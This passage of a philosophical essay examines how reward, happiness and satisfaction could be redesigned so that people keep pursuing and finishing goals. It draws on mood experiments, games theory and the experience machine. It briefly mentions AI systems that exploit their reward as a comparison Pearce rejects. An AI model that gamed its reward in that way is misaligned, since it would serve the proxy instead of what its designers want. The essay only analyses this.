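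All the weights were positive, and $w_3$ was larger than $w_2$. If someone gambles on winning £2 or nothing, $E$ is 1. Getting nothing makes $\delta$ equal to −1, so happiness changes by $w_2 - w_3$, which is negative. If the gamble is between nothing and losing £2, getting nothing changes happiness by $w_3 - w_2$, which is positive. Getting nothing can therefore raise or lower happiness, depending on the other possible outcome. Rutledge and colleagues found this pattern again among 18,420 players of a phone game. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prediction errors had more weight than expected payouts.

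Not only surprises but also guaranteed rewards and promising gambles raise happiness in this equation, which has no term for getting used to them. If every gamble were worth £1 more on average, predicted happiness would be higher by about 2.6 times $w_2$ for as long as the better gambles continued. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that expectations would adapt to such a lasting change, but they couldn't test this because their task never included one.

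The finding that happiness stayed flat while earnings rose is weaker evidence than it looks. Earnings accumulate even if each choice pays about the same as the last, so a person whose happiness depended only on recent rewards would also have reported no rise. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed data from 17,658 of the phone players, recent rewards predicted happiness about as well as Rutledge and colleagues' equation (an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.60). The average correlation for Daswani and Leike's own definition of happiness was 0.56. They call the results inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to 0, which makes reward and prediction error almost equal.

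A smaller experiment, in which half of the gambles ended without revealing the outcome, gives better evidence that expectations matter. Choosing a promising gamble made people happier even if they never learned the result, but a given payout pleased them less if the gamble had been promising. Low expectations therefore make a good outcome more pleasing, but they also make the wait less pleasant, which matters in a long pursuit because most of it is waiting.

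Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. Participants could see the prize for each car but had to learn which was more likely to win. Their happiness depended more on whether their car won, and on how surprising the result was, than on the size of the prize. But a simple count of recent wins and losses predicted happiness about as well as a model that included surprise. When one car stayed the favourite, the count explained 57% of the variation in happiness and the surprise model explained 58%. When the favourite kept changing, the count explained 63% and the surprise model 62%.

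People were also happier on average when the favourite stayed the same (55 against 49.5 out of 100), and they won 81% of those races compared with 63% of the others. If happiness depended only on surprise, accurate expectations would have removed this difference. The tasks were short, though, so expectations may not have had time to become accurate.

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts theories in which mood tracks momentum, meaning whether rewards are getting better, with a theory in which mood tracks the average level of reward minus the cost of getting it. Suppose each day of a project gives a reward of 10 and has an effort cost of 4, and a designer adds a pursuit reward of 3. The level theory predicts that mood rises from 6 to 9 and stays there, while the momentum theories predict that it rises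 for a while and then returns to where it began.

The equations in both kinds of theory can also include a baseline, like $w_0$ above. When 163 volunteers repeated Carrillo and colleagues' tasks two weeks later, their baselines were reasonably stable. Wang and colleagues found slightly lower baselines in people with more symptoms of depression. Neither result shows what sets the baseline, but the baseline is an obvious target for a redesign.

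### Why people can't simply reward themselves

Ainslie (2013) argues that people already produce much of their own reward, through imagination, games and taking an interest in things. Appetite, by which he means something like curiosity or suspense, limits this reward. It builds up while people wait and runs out as they indulge it. Because people overvalue immediate rewards, they are always tempted to use up their appetite too soon.

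His main example is solitaire. A player who is one illegal move away from winning could make the move and enjoy the win, but usually doesn't, because cheating makes the game matter less. The player also can't make a card matter just by deciding that it should. Someone offered a million dollars to care intensely about the next card couldn't do it. People have to build up an activity's importance gradually, and they lose it if they reward themselves whenever they like.

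Self-generated reward therefore lasts longer when people tie it to rare or surprising events. Children move from noughts and crosses to draughts, and later to chess, as each game becomes predictable. Real goals, such as reaching a mountain's summit, work especially well because people can't change what counts as success, as they can in a daydream whenever it gets dull. Obstacles also add suspense, as long as the person believes they are necessary. This would explain why challenging goals keep their value, and it suggests that a pursuit reward given equally for every step would soon feel like very little.

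Ainslie's account also suggests a risk to finishing, because milestones can start to compete with the goal they were meant to mark. In human versions of reward farming, a student may come to prefer good grades to understanding the subject, or a dealer may prefer acquiring valuables to selling them.

The evidence for this is mostly everyday examples, although Ainslie does cite an experiment in which people enjoyed unexplained gifts more than gifts that were explained immediately. He admits that his account is much less precise than the standard models of learning. He also distinguishes pleasures that rest can restore, such as playing cards, from those it can never fully restore, such as hearing a particular joke.

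### Ten per cent better every year

An agent that needs surprises could try to arrange a life that keeps improving. The arithmetic is discouraging. If pleasure grows by 10% a year, it is nearly 14,000 times its original level after a century, and it reaches $10^{47}$ times that level in under 1,200 years:

$$1.1^n = 10^{47}, \qquad n = \frac{47}{\log_{10} 1.1} \approx 1{,}136$$

Suppose an intense pleasure takes a microgram of extra chemicals in the brain, and the amount grows in proportion to the pleasure. After 1,136 years, the chemicals would have a mass of $10^{38}$ kilograms, about 50 million times that of the Sun. A ball with the density of water would collapse into a black hole if it were only a few times heavier than this.

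Smaller steps might not be enough. People tend to notice a change only when it is large enough relative to what is already there, so an extra 100 grams is obvious to someone carrying 1 kilogram but not to someone carrying 20. If pleasure works the same way, a fixed yearly increase would soon go unnoticed.

A digital mind could store its pleasure as a number instead. The largest number in the standard 64-bit format is about $10^{308}$, which would allow more than 7,000 years of growth at 10% a year, and the mind could then switch to a larger format. But a larger number in memory isn't obviously a larger pleasure. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change its best policy, so we couldn't tell from its choices whether it felt any better. Growth might not even surprise the mind, because after a century of 10% improvements it would expect another and be disappointed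 by 9%.

There are reasons to be reluctant to delete the treadmill, even if only for good events. Good events may feel good partly by comparison with less good ones. Removing adaptation also comes close to removing boredom, which stops people from repeating one pleasure forever. The two aren't quite the same, since boredom makes someone stop replaying an album, while adaptation makes owning a thousand albums feel ordinary. Changing people's surroundings therefore seems a safer first step than changing how their minds work. This caution makes less sense if people inherit a set point that no change in their surroundings can shift.

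Diminishing returns are another obstacle to endless improvement, but they don't explain the treadmill. A second car usually adds less to someone's life than the first, which slows the rise in satisfaction but doesn't reverse it. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, each doubling adds the same amount, and the gain lasts. The Swedish lottery winners, who were still more satisfied with their lives years later, fit this pattern better than a full return to baseline. Diminishing returns are a good objection to seeking satisfaction through more possessions, but a much weaker one to changing how strongly a brain responds to what it already has.

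### Raising the baseline

In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) proposes raising people's baseline mood substantially. They would still feel better when things went well and worse when they went badly. These differences between good and better feelings, which Pearce calls *gradients of well-being*, would guide people as pleasure and pain do now. He thinks a lasting change will ultimately require editing genes, because the brain counteracts constant stimulation, for instance by reducing the number of receptors.

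In Rutledge and colleagues' equation, this amounts to raising the constant $w_0$. Adding 20 points to it would raise every rating by 20 without changing the difference between a good day and a bad one, and nothing in the equation would make the increase fade. Daswani and Leike's definition has no such constant.

The main technical difficulty is that raising all of a person's feelings may compress the differences between them. Suppose feelings can range from −10 to 10, and ordinary events move them between −5 and 5. Raising everything by 7 would put them between 2 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so every difference has to shrink by a fifth to fit. Two options that the person could only just tell apart by feeling would then seem the same. Rayo and Becker's forager has the same problem with her bounded scale. A designer could raise the maximum, make feelings easier to tell apart, or rely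 more on explicit reasoning. Pearce points out that some people already live near the top of the human range and remain motivated and clear-headed, although their drive may be part of what makes them cheerful.

Pearce agrees that raising liking while abolishing wanting would be a failure, because it would produce a creature that enjoys itself and does nothing. He proposes raising liking and leaving wanting intact. As evidence that this is possible, he cites GLP-1 drugs, which he says reduce cravings without dulling pleasure. If he is right, wanting can be lowered without lowering liking, but this doesn't show that liking can be raised for life without lowering wanting, as his proposal requires.

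Pearce also rejects the comparison with AI systems that exploit their reward. He argues that a program's reward is a proxy for what its designer wants, but no outside designer gave people their feelings as a proxy for flourishing, so there is no gap between proxy and goal to exploit. This seems to overlook that people have goals of their own, such as finishing a degree, and use their feelings as evidence of how those goals are going. If they felt equally good whatever happened, they would lose that evidence. Pearce's plan avoids this problem only as long as the differences between feelings remain.

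A higher baseline mood might also change how people see events. In some models that Carrillo and colleagues tested, a good mood makes outcomes look better than they are. People with a permanently better mood might be more willing to make an effort, but also more likely to overlook failure. The size of this effect is unknown, and simulations showed that it is hard to estimate from mood ratings.

### Moving between pleasures

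Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, blames the failure of pleasure-giving drugs on two feedback loops. With tolerance, each use weakens the effect of the next. With rebound, coming down brings the opposite feeling, so too much of something calming leaves a person anxious for a long time, and too much of something exhilarating leaves them mildly depressed.

His redesign would remove the rebound and use tolerance to move people between three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria includes the excitement of exercise or anticipation, slow euphoria includes the comfort of a hug, and spiritual euphoria concerns how someone sees life as a whole. Feeling one kind would temporarily dull it and make another kind easier to feel. He imagines two people who are intensely motivated in the morning, wildly creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They always feel wonderful but never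 feel compelled to stay in one state.

Simple arithmetic shows why rotating pleasures could work. Suppose each use of a pleasure halves its strength, and each period of rest restores half of what is missing. Someone who never rests gets 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and soon almost nothing. Someone who rotates between three pleasures gets about 0.86 each time. However, this assumes that pleasures fade only from tiredness. If some of the fading is learning, as Ainslie argues, rest won't reverse it. A permanent loss of just 1% with each use would leave a pleasure at 37% of its strength after 100 rounds. And if happiness is prediction error, an agent would learn to expect a regular daily cycle and get less happiness from it.

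Gómez-Emilsson takes the danger to motivation seriously because fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing when they feel it, which is why people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant activity for tens of hours. Cycling between pleasures should prevent this, but it also moves people on whether or not they have finished anything. A novelist with this cycle would wake up eager to write every morning, but might be as eager to start a new book as to finish the old one. To help with finishing, the designer would have to make some of the pleasure depend on it.

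If such a cycle is possible, why hasn't evolution produced it? Gómez-Emilsson answers that these states use a lot of energy, which our ancestors couldn't spare and many people now can. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much energy they use. His answer also doesn't address the possibility that satisfaction fades because fading keeps it informative, which would still be useful to people with plenty to eat.

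### Satisfaction or persistence?

The proposals depend on different assumptions about satisfaction, and most of them don't try to make people finish things.

| Change | What satisfaction would have to be | Would it last? | Likely effect on finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward for every step of pursuit | The level of reward | Yes | Weakens the reason to finish |
| Permanently low expectations | Prediction error | Only if the agent can't learn | Harmful if all options look alike |
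| Constant improvement | Prediction error, in an agent that ignores trends | Until resources run out | Helps if the improvement requires finishing |
| Rare or surprising rewards | A response limited by appetite | In bursts, while goals stay challenging | Helps, unless milestones replace the goal |
| Higher baseline | A constant plus responses to events | Yes, if nothing resets the constant | Little, if differences survive |
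| Moving between pleasures | A level that tires and recovers | Yes, if rest restores it fully | None built in |

A higher baseline fits the mood experiments best, since people's ratings seem to include a fairly stable constant. It could be combined with an unchanged reward for attainment, so that the agent gets satisfaction from the baseline and still has the reward gap as a reason to finish. For an ideal agent with an endless series of goals, raising the baseline doesn't change the advantage of finishing.

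An agent that still has to learn, like the contented maze agent, is a harder case. Optimism about unfamiliar places would have made that agent explore, but by Daswani and Leike's definition it would also have made the agent unhappy whenever those places turned out to be ordinary.

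## Can a pursuit stay enjoyable if its end no longer matters?

People can enjoy pursuing an end that has no importance outside the pursuit, such as winning a board game. But players usually have to care about winning while they play, so games don't show that people could enjoy themselves just as much if they stopped caring altogether. Other activities, such as going for a walk, have no end to care about.

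### Activities that can't be finished

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates actions that are incomplete until they reach their end from actions that are complete at every moment. Someone who is learning something hasn't yet learned it, and stops learning it once they have. But someone who is seeing has already seen, and can go on seeing.

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, calls activities that aim at a final state *telic*, from the Greek for "goal", and the others *atelic*. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic, because a walker can stop but never reaches a point where there is no more walking to do. (Aristotle himself lists walking as incomplete, perhaps because he was thinking of walking from one place to another.)

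Setiya uses the distinction to explain a midlife crisis that successful people can have. They still see good reasons for everything they do, yet it feels empty. His example is John Stuart Mill, who had a breakdown at 20. Mill's upbringing had prepared him to reform the world, but he realized that he would not be happy even if all his reforms happened at once.

According to Setiya, finishing a project removes something that gave a person's life direction. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". New projects have the same problem, and living forever would only allow more of them. This complaint differs from the hedonic treadmill because it would apply even if the satisfaction from each success lasted. It is also milder than Schopenhauer's view that people swing between the pain of wanting and the boredom of having nothing to want. Setiya replies to Schopenhauer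 that a scientist can enjoy working towards a solution she doesn't yet have.

Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities. For example, someone could write an essay in order to study Aristotle, rather than the other way round. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, an article on his 2017 book *Midlife*, gives parenting and spending time with friends as other examples.

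This resembles moving reward from attainment to pursuit, which raises the question of whether the scientist would still solve her problems. Setiya admits that nobody can do philosophy without reading a book or working through a problem, and a scientist who loves being at work needs problems in the same way. If another problem is ready, she loses nothing by solving the current one, but her love of the work gives her little reason to solve it. Setiya doesn't ask her to stop valuing solutions for themselves, though he is tempted, with "much self-doubt", by the idea that in an ideal life people could treat finished projects purely as means.

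That idea works badly when someone else needs the result. A volunteer in a mountain rescue team may love searching, but if she saw finding the lost walker as merely a way to enjoy a day's searching, she would misunderstand what the search is for. Setiya distinguishes the ideal life from the best life in actual circumstances, so he could reply that an ideal world would have no lost walkers. In the actual world, his remedy should add to the rescuer's concern for the walker rather than replace it.

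### Trying to win for the sake of trying

Games seem to let people value the pursuit while still aiming at the end. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A marathon runner, for example, wants to reach the finish line by running, even though a taxi would be faster. In Suits's full definition, the *prelusory goal* is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball passing through a hoop. The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of achieving it, such as using a ladder. Winning, the *lusory goal*, means reaching the prelusory goal by permitted means. Players also need the *lusory attitude*, which means accepting the rules because they make the activity possible.

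Suits adds, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), that the goal of taking part in a game is not strictly part of the game. Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* distinguishes two kinds of player. An *achievement player* ultimately wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows, such as money. A *striving player* ultimately wants to take part, and adopts the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen, who developed the idea in his 2020 book *Games: Agency as Art*, allows that one person can be both.

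Nguyen's evidence that striving play exists includes his own racquetball games with his wife, in which they were evenly matched. He imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil the games, even though he tries his hardest to win each one.

He also describes "stupid games", in which winning isn't the point. They are fun only if people try to win, but they are most fun when people fail. In Bag On Your Head, players stumble around with paper bags on their heads, trying to pull off everyone else's. The last one still wearing a bag wins, and the best part is watching how long the winner takes to notice.

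### The player who remembers why

A striving player therefore has to try to win without ultimately wanting to. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father money so that he could bankrupt him again. This is reward farming, and the boy's reasoning is sound if beating his father is what he enjoys. Nguyen argues that an adult who always remembered why she was playing would behave similarly. In untimed chess, she might put off winning or avoid a move that would make the rest of the game easy.

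But she would have much less reason to delay winning if she could start another game. Suppose each move of a good game is worth 1 to her and winning is worth 5. If she could win now but prolongs the game for 20 moves, she gets 25. If she wins now and plays 20 moves of a new game, she also gets 25, and she is 20 moves closer to her next win. Like an agent whose goals keep reappearing, she gains from delay only when nothing as good follows.

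Nguyen's other reason is stronger. A player who kept calculating how to prolong her enjoyment would worry about winning too soon as well as about losing, and could never become absorbed in the game. He supports this psychological claim with the experience of playing, not with experiments. He accepts some exceptions, such as chess tutors who choose moves to help their students learn.

The pleasure of absorption is an example of the *paradox of hedonism*, Henry Sidgwick's name for the difficulty of getting pleasure by aiming directly at it. Sidgwick thought a rational person could still seek pleasure, but should "to some extent put it out of sight" and aim at something else. Mill drew a similar lesson from his breakdown, though Setiya points out that Mill was already aiming at other people's happiness when he broke down.

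According to Nguyen, players manage this by creating a temporary self inside their ordinary one. The temporary self wants only to win. The ordinary self stays in the background, checks now and then whether the game is still fun, and can end it if a fire alarm goes off. In reward-design terms, the player is both designer and agent. Her objective as designer is a good struggle, but she rewards herself as agent for winning.

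The player also has to be able to drop the aim afterwards. Players who fought over green tokens all evening sweep them into a bag without regret, and if a game of charades is making everyone miserable, winning it soon seems pointless. Nguyen calls such aims *disposable ends*. The players aren't just pretending to care, because their choices really do follow from the aim of winning, whereas a con man who pretends to love a millionaire is guided throughout by his wish for money. Their wish to win also differs from the fear people feel at a horror film, which doesn't make them run from the monster. Camp, in a reply to Nguyen, finds disposable ends less unusual than they sound, because people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or to meet others.

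The method doesn't work for everything. A chess player can forget for an hour that she is playing for fun, but fun is still her reason. Love is different, because someone whose ultimate reason for loving another person is their own pleasure doesn't really love that person, even if they have put the reason out of mind.

### Taking away the care

Suppose a designer makes writing so rewarding that a novelist no longer cares whether she finishes her book. Would she still enjoy writing it?

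Stupid games suggest that a pursuit can stop being enjoyable when its end no longer matters, since they stop being funny when nobody tries to win. Nguyen enjoys the grace of his own movements in both dancing and climbing, but in climbing part of the beauty is that a movement solves a problem set by the rock. If he no longer cared about getting up, the same movements would solve nothing. Ainslie's solitaire player similarly spoils the game by cheating. If writing is like this, the redesign defeats itself, because it removes the concern that made the pursuit enjoyable.

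The best reply is that someone can care about an end without getting much extra pleasure from reaching it. Nguyen can try as hard as he likes at racquetball and be just as content after losing. A designer might therefore make pursuit as pleasant as attainment and still leave the novelist wanting to finish, which should be possible if wanting and liking are separate enough. This probably has a limit. Nguyen counts the gripping experience of success and failure as one sign that a player's aim is genuine, and someone who felt nothing on failing would be hard to tell from someone who didn't care.

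The opposite view is that an activity can be enjoyable without a goal. Dancing alone with headphones on, Nguyen's example, has no goal, and even pursuits that have one include pleasures that don't depend on it. A man who has never caught a fish may still love the river. He could go on enjoying himself however long he kept failing, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that if nobody needs the fish.

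One objection is that the angler is no longer really fishing if he doesn't care about catching anything. He is enjoying the riverbank, and we learn little about fishing from his pleasure. A more practical objection is that he has lost a reason to change his bait when nothing bites. A rescue team that enjoyed fruitless searches as much as successful ones would have to rely on its records to notice that its methods were failing.

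Philosophers also disagree about how much failure reduces the value of playing a game. Thomas Hurka holds that playing games is valuable because it involves difficult achievements, so someone who never succeeds would seem to miss most of the value. Nguyen thinks much of the value is aesthetic, and a player can find an elegant move in a game she loses.

Nguyen's account poses a problem for finishing, however, because a striving player works wholeheartedly during the game but gives it up when it stops being fun. A novelist with the same attitude might concentrate fully on her book every day in March and abandon it in April. People who enjoy their resolutions do tend to keep them, but a long project usually has dull stretches, and getting through those takes an aim that isn't disposable.

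### Is satisfaction without attainment worth having?

Robert Nozick's 1974 *experience machine* would give people any experiences they wanted. Someone connected to it could feel that they were writing a great poem or loving someone who loved them back. In his 1989 version, people connect for life and forget that they did. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and philosophers have used the refusal against *prudential hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the refusal can't prove hedonism false by itself, since people can value the wrong things. The stronger argument is that reality matters to so many people, and the best explanation is that it is valuable.

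Unlike someone in the machine, the novelist who happily never finishes knows she has no book, and her work is real. But both are satisfied without achieving what they set out to do.

Later surveys changed Nozick's question in several ways, with very different results.

| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Connect, in Nozick's own version | 16% |
| Weijers, students | Connect a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | 55% |
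| De Brigard, students | Stay connected, when real life is in a maximum-security prison | 88% |
| Weijers, American adults | Connect for life | 42% |
| Weijers, American adults | The same, when family and friends are in machines of their own | 68% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Connect to a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take an experience pill | 53% |

Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He attributes their answers to *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), he adds aversion to risk as another explanation and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. If he is right, people who refuse Nozick's machine may want to keep their present life, whether or not it is real.

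The often-cited 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's study were three of the 24 students told that their real life would be in prison, as Weijers (2013) notes in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* The figure is therefore a poor test of whether reality matters. When the alternative was an unspecified life very different from the one they knew, 59% of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine, as did 71% of a more varied sample surveyed by Basil Smith. These results are better evidence of status quo bias, though leaving also meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers (2018) tested the importance of relationships directly in *Experience Machine Experiments*. More people chose to connect when their family and friends had already done so, even though they would meet only simulated versions of them. Relationships may therefore account for much of reality's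 appeal.

The pill that Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested in *Nozick's experience machine* is closer to a redesigned reward, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should suit the situation, but that is the right question to ask about the novelist. About half of the participants would have taken the pill, so people don't seem to share a strong intuition against feeling better than their circumstances warrant.

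Hedonists have also tried to explain the refusals in terms of pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. To defend this fully, he would need to show that people who knowingly choose less pleasure are unconsciously seeking more. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues against such views on the grounds that wanting and liking are separate in the brain. That is good evidence that people want things other than pleasure, but a prudential hedonist can accept that they do, because wanting something doesn't make it good for you.

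Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. Most people seem to think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real life also does some good for others, so the judgement may be about morality rather than what is good for the person living it.

The same comparison works for two novelists who are equally happy for forty years, though one finishes ten books and the other none. The first life may seem better, but perhaps only because we are thinking of the readers. If nobody ever reads the books, the difference seems smaller, though someone who values achievement for its own sake would say that some difference remains. A prudential hedonist would say that the two lives are equally good for the novelists whether or not the books have readers. But if people would read the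 books, even a hedonist has a reason to want them finished, because the readers' pleasure counts too.
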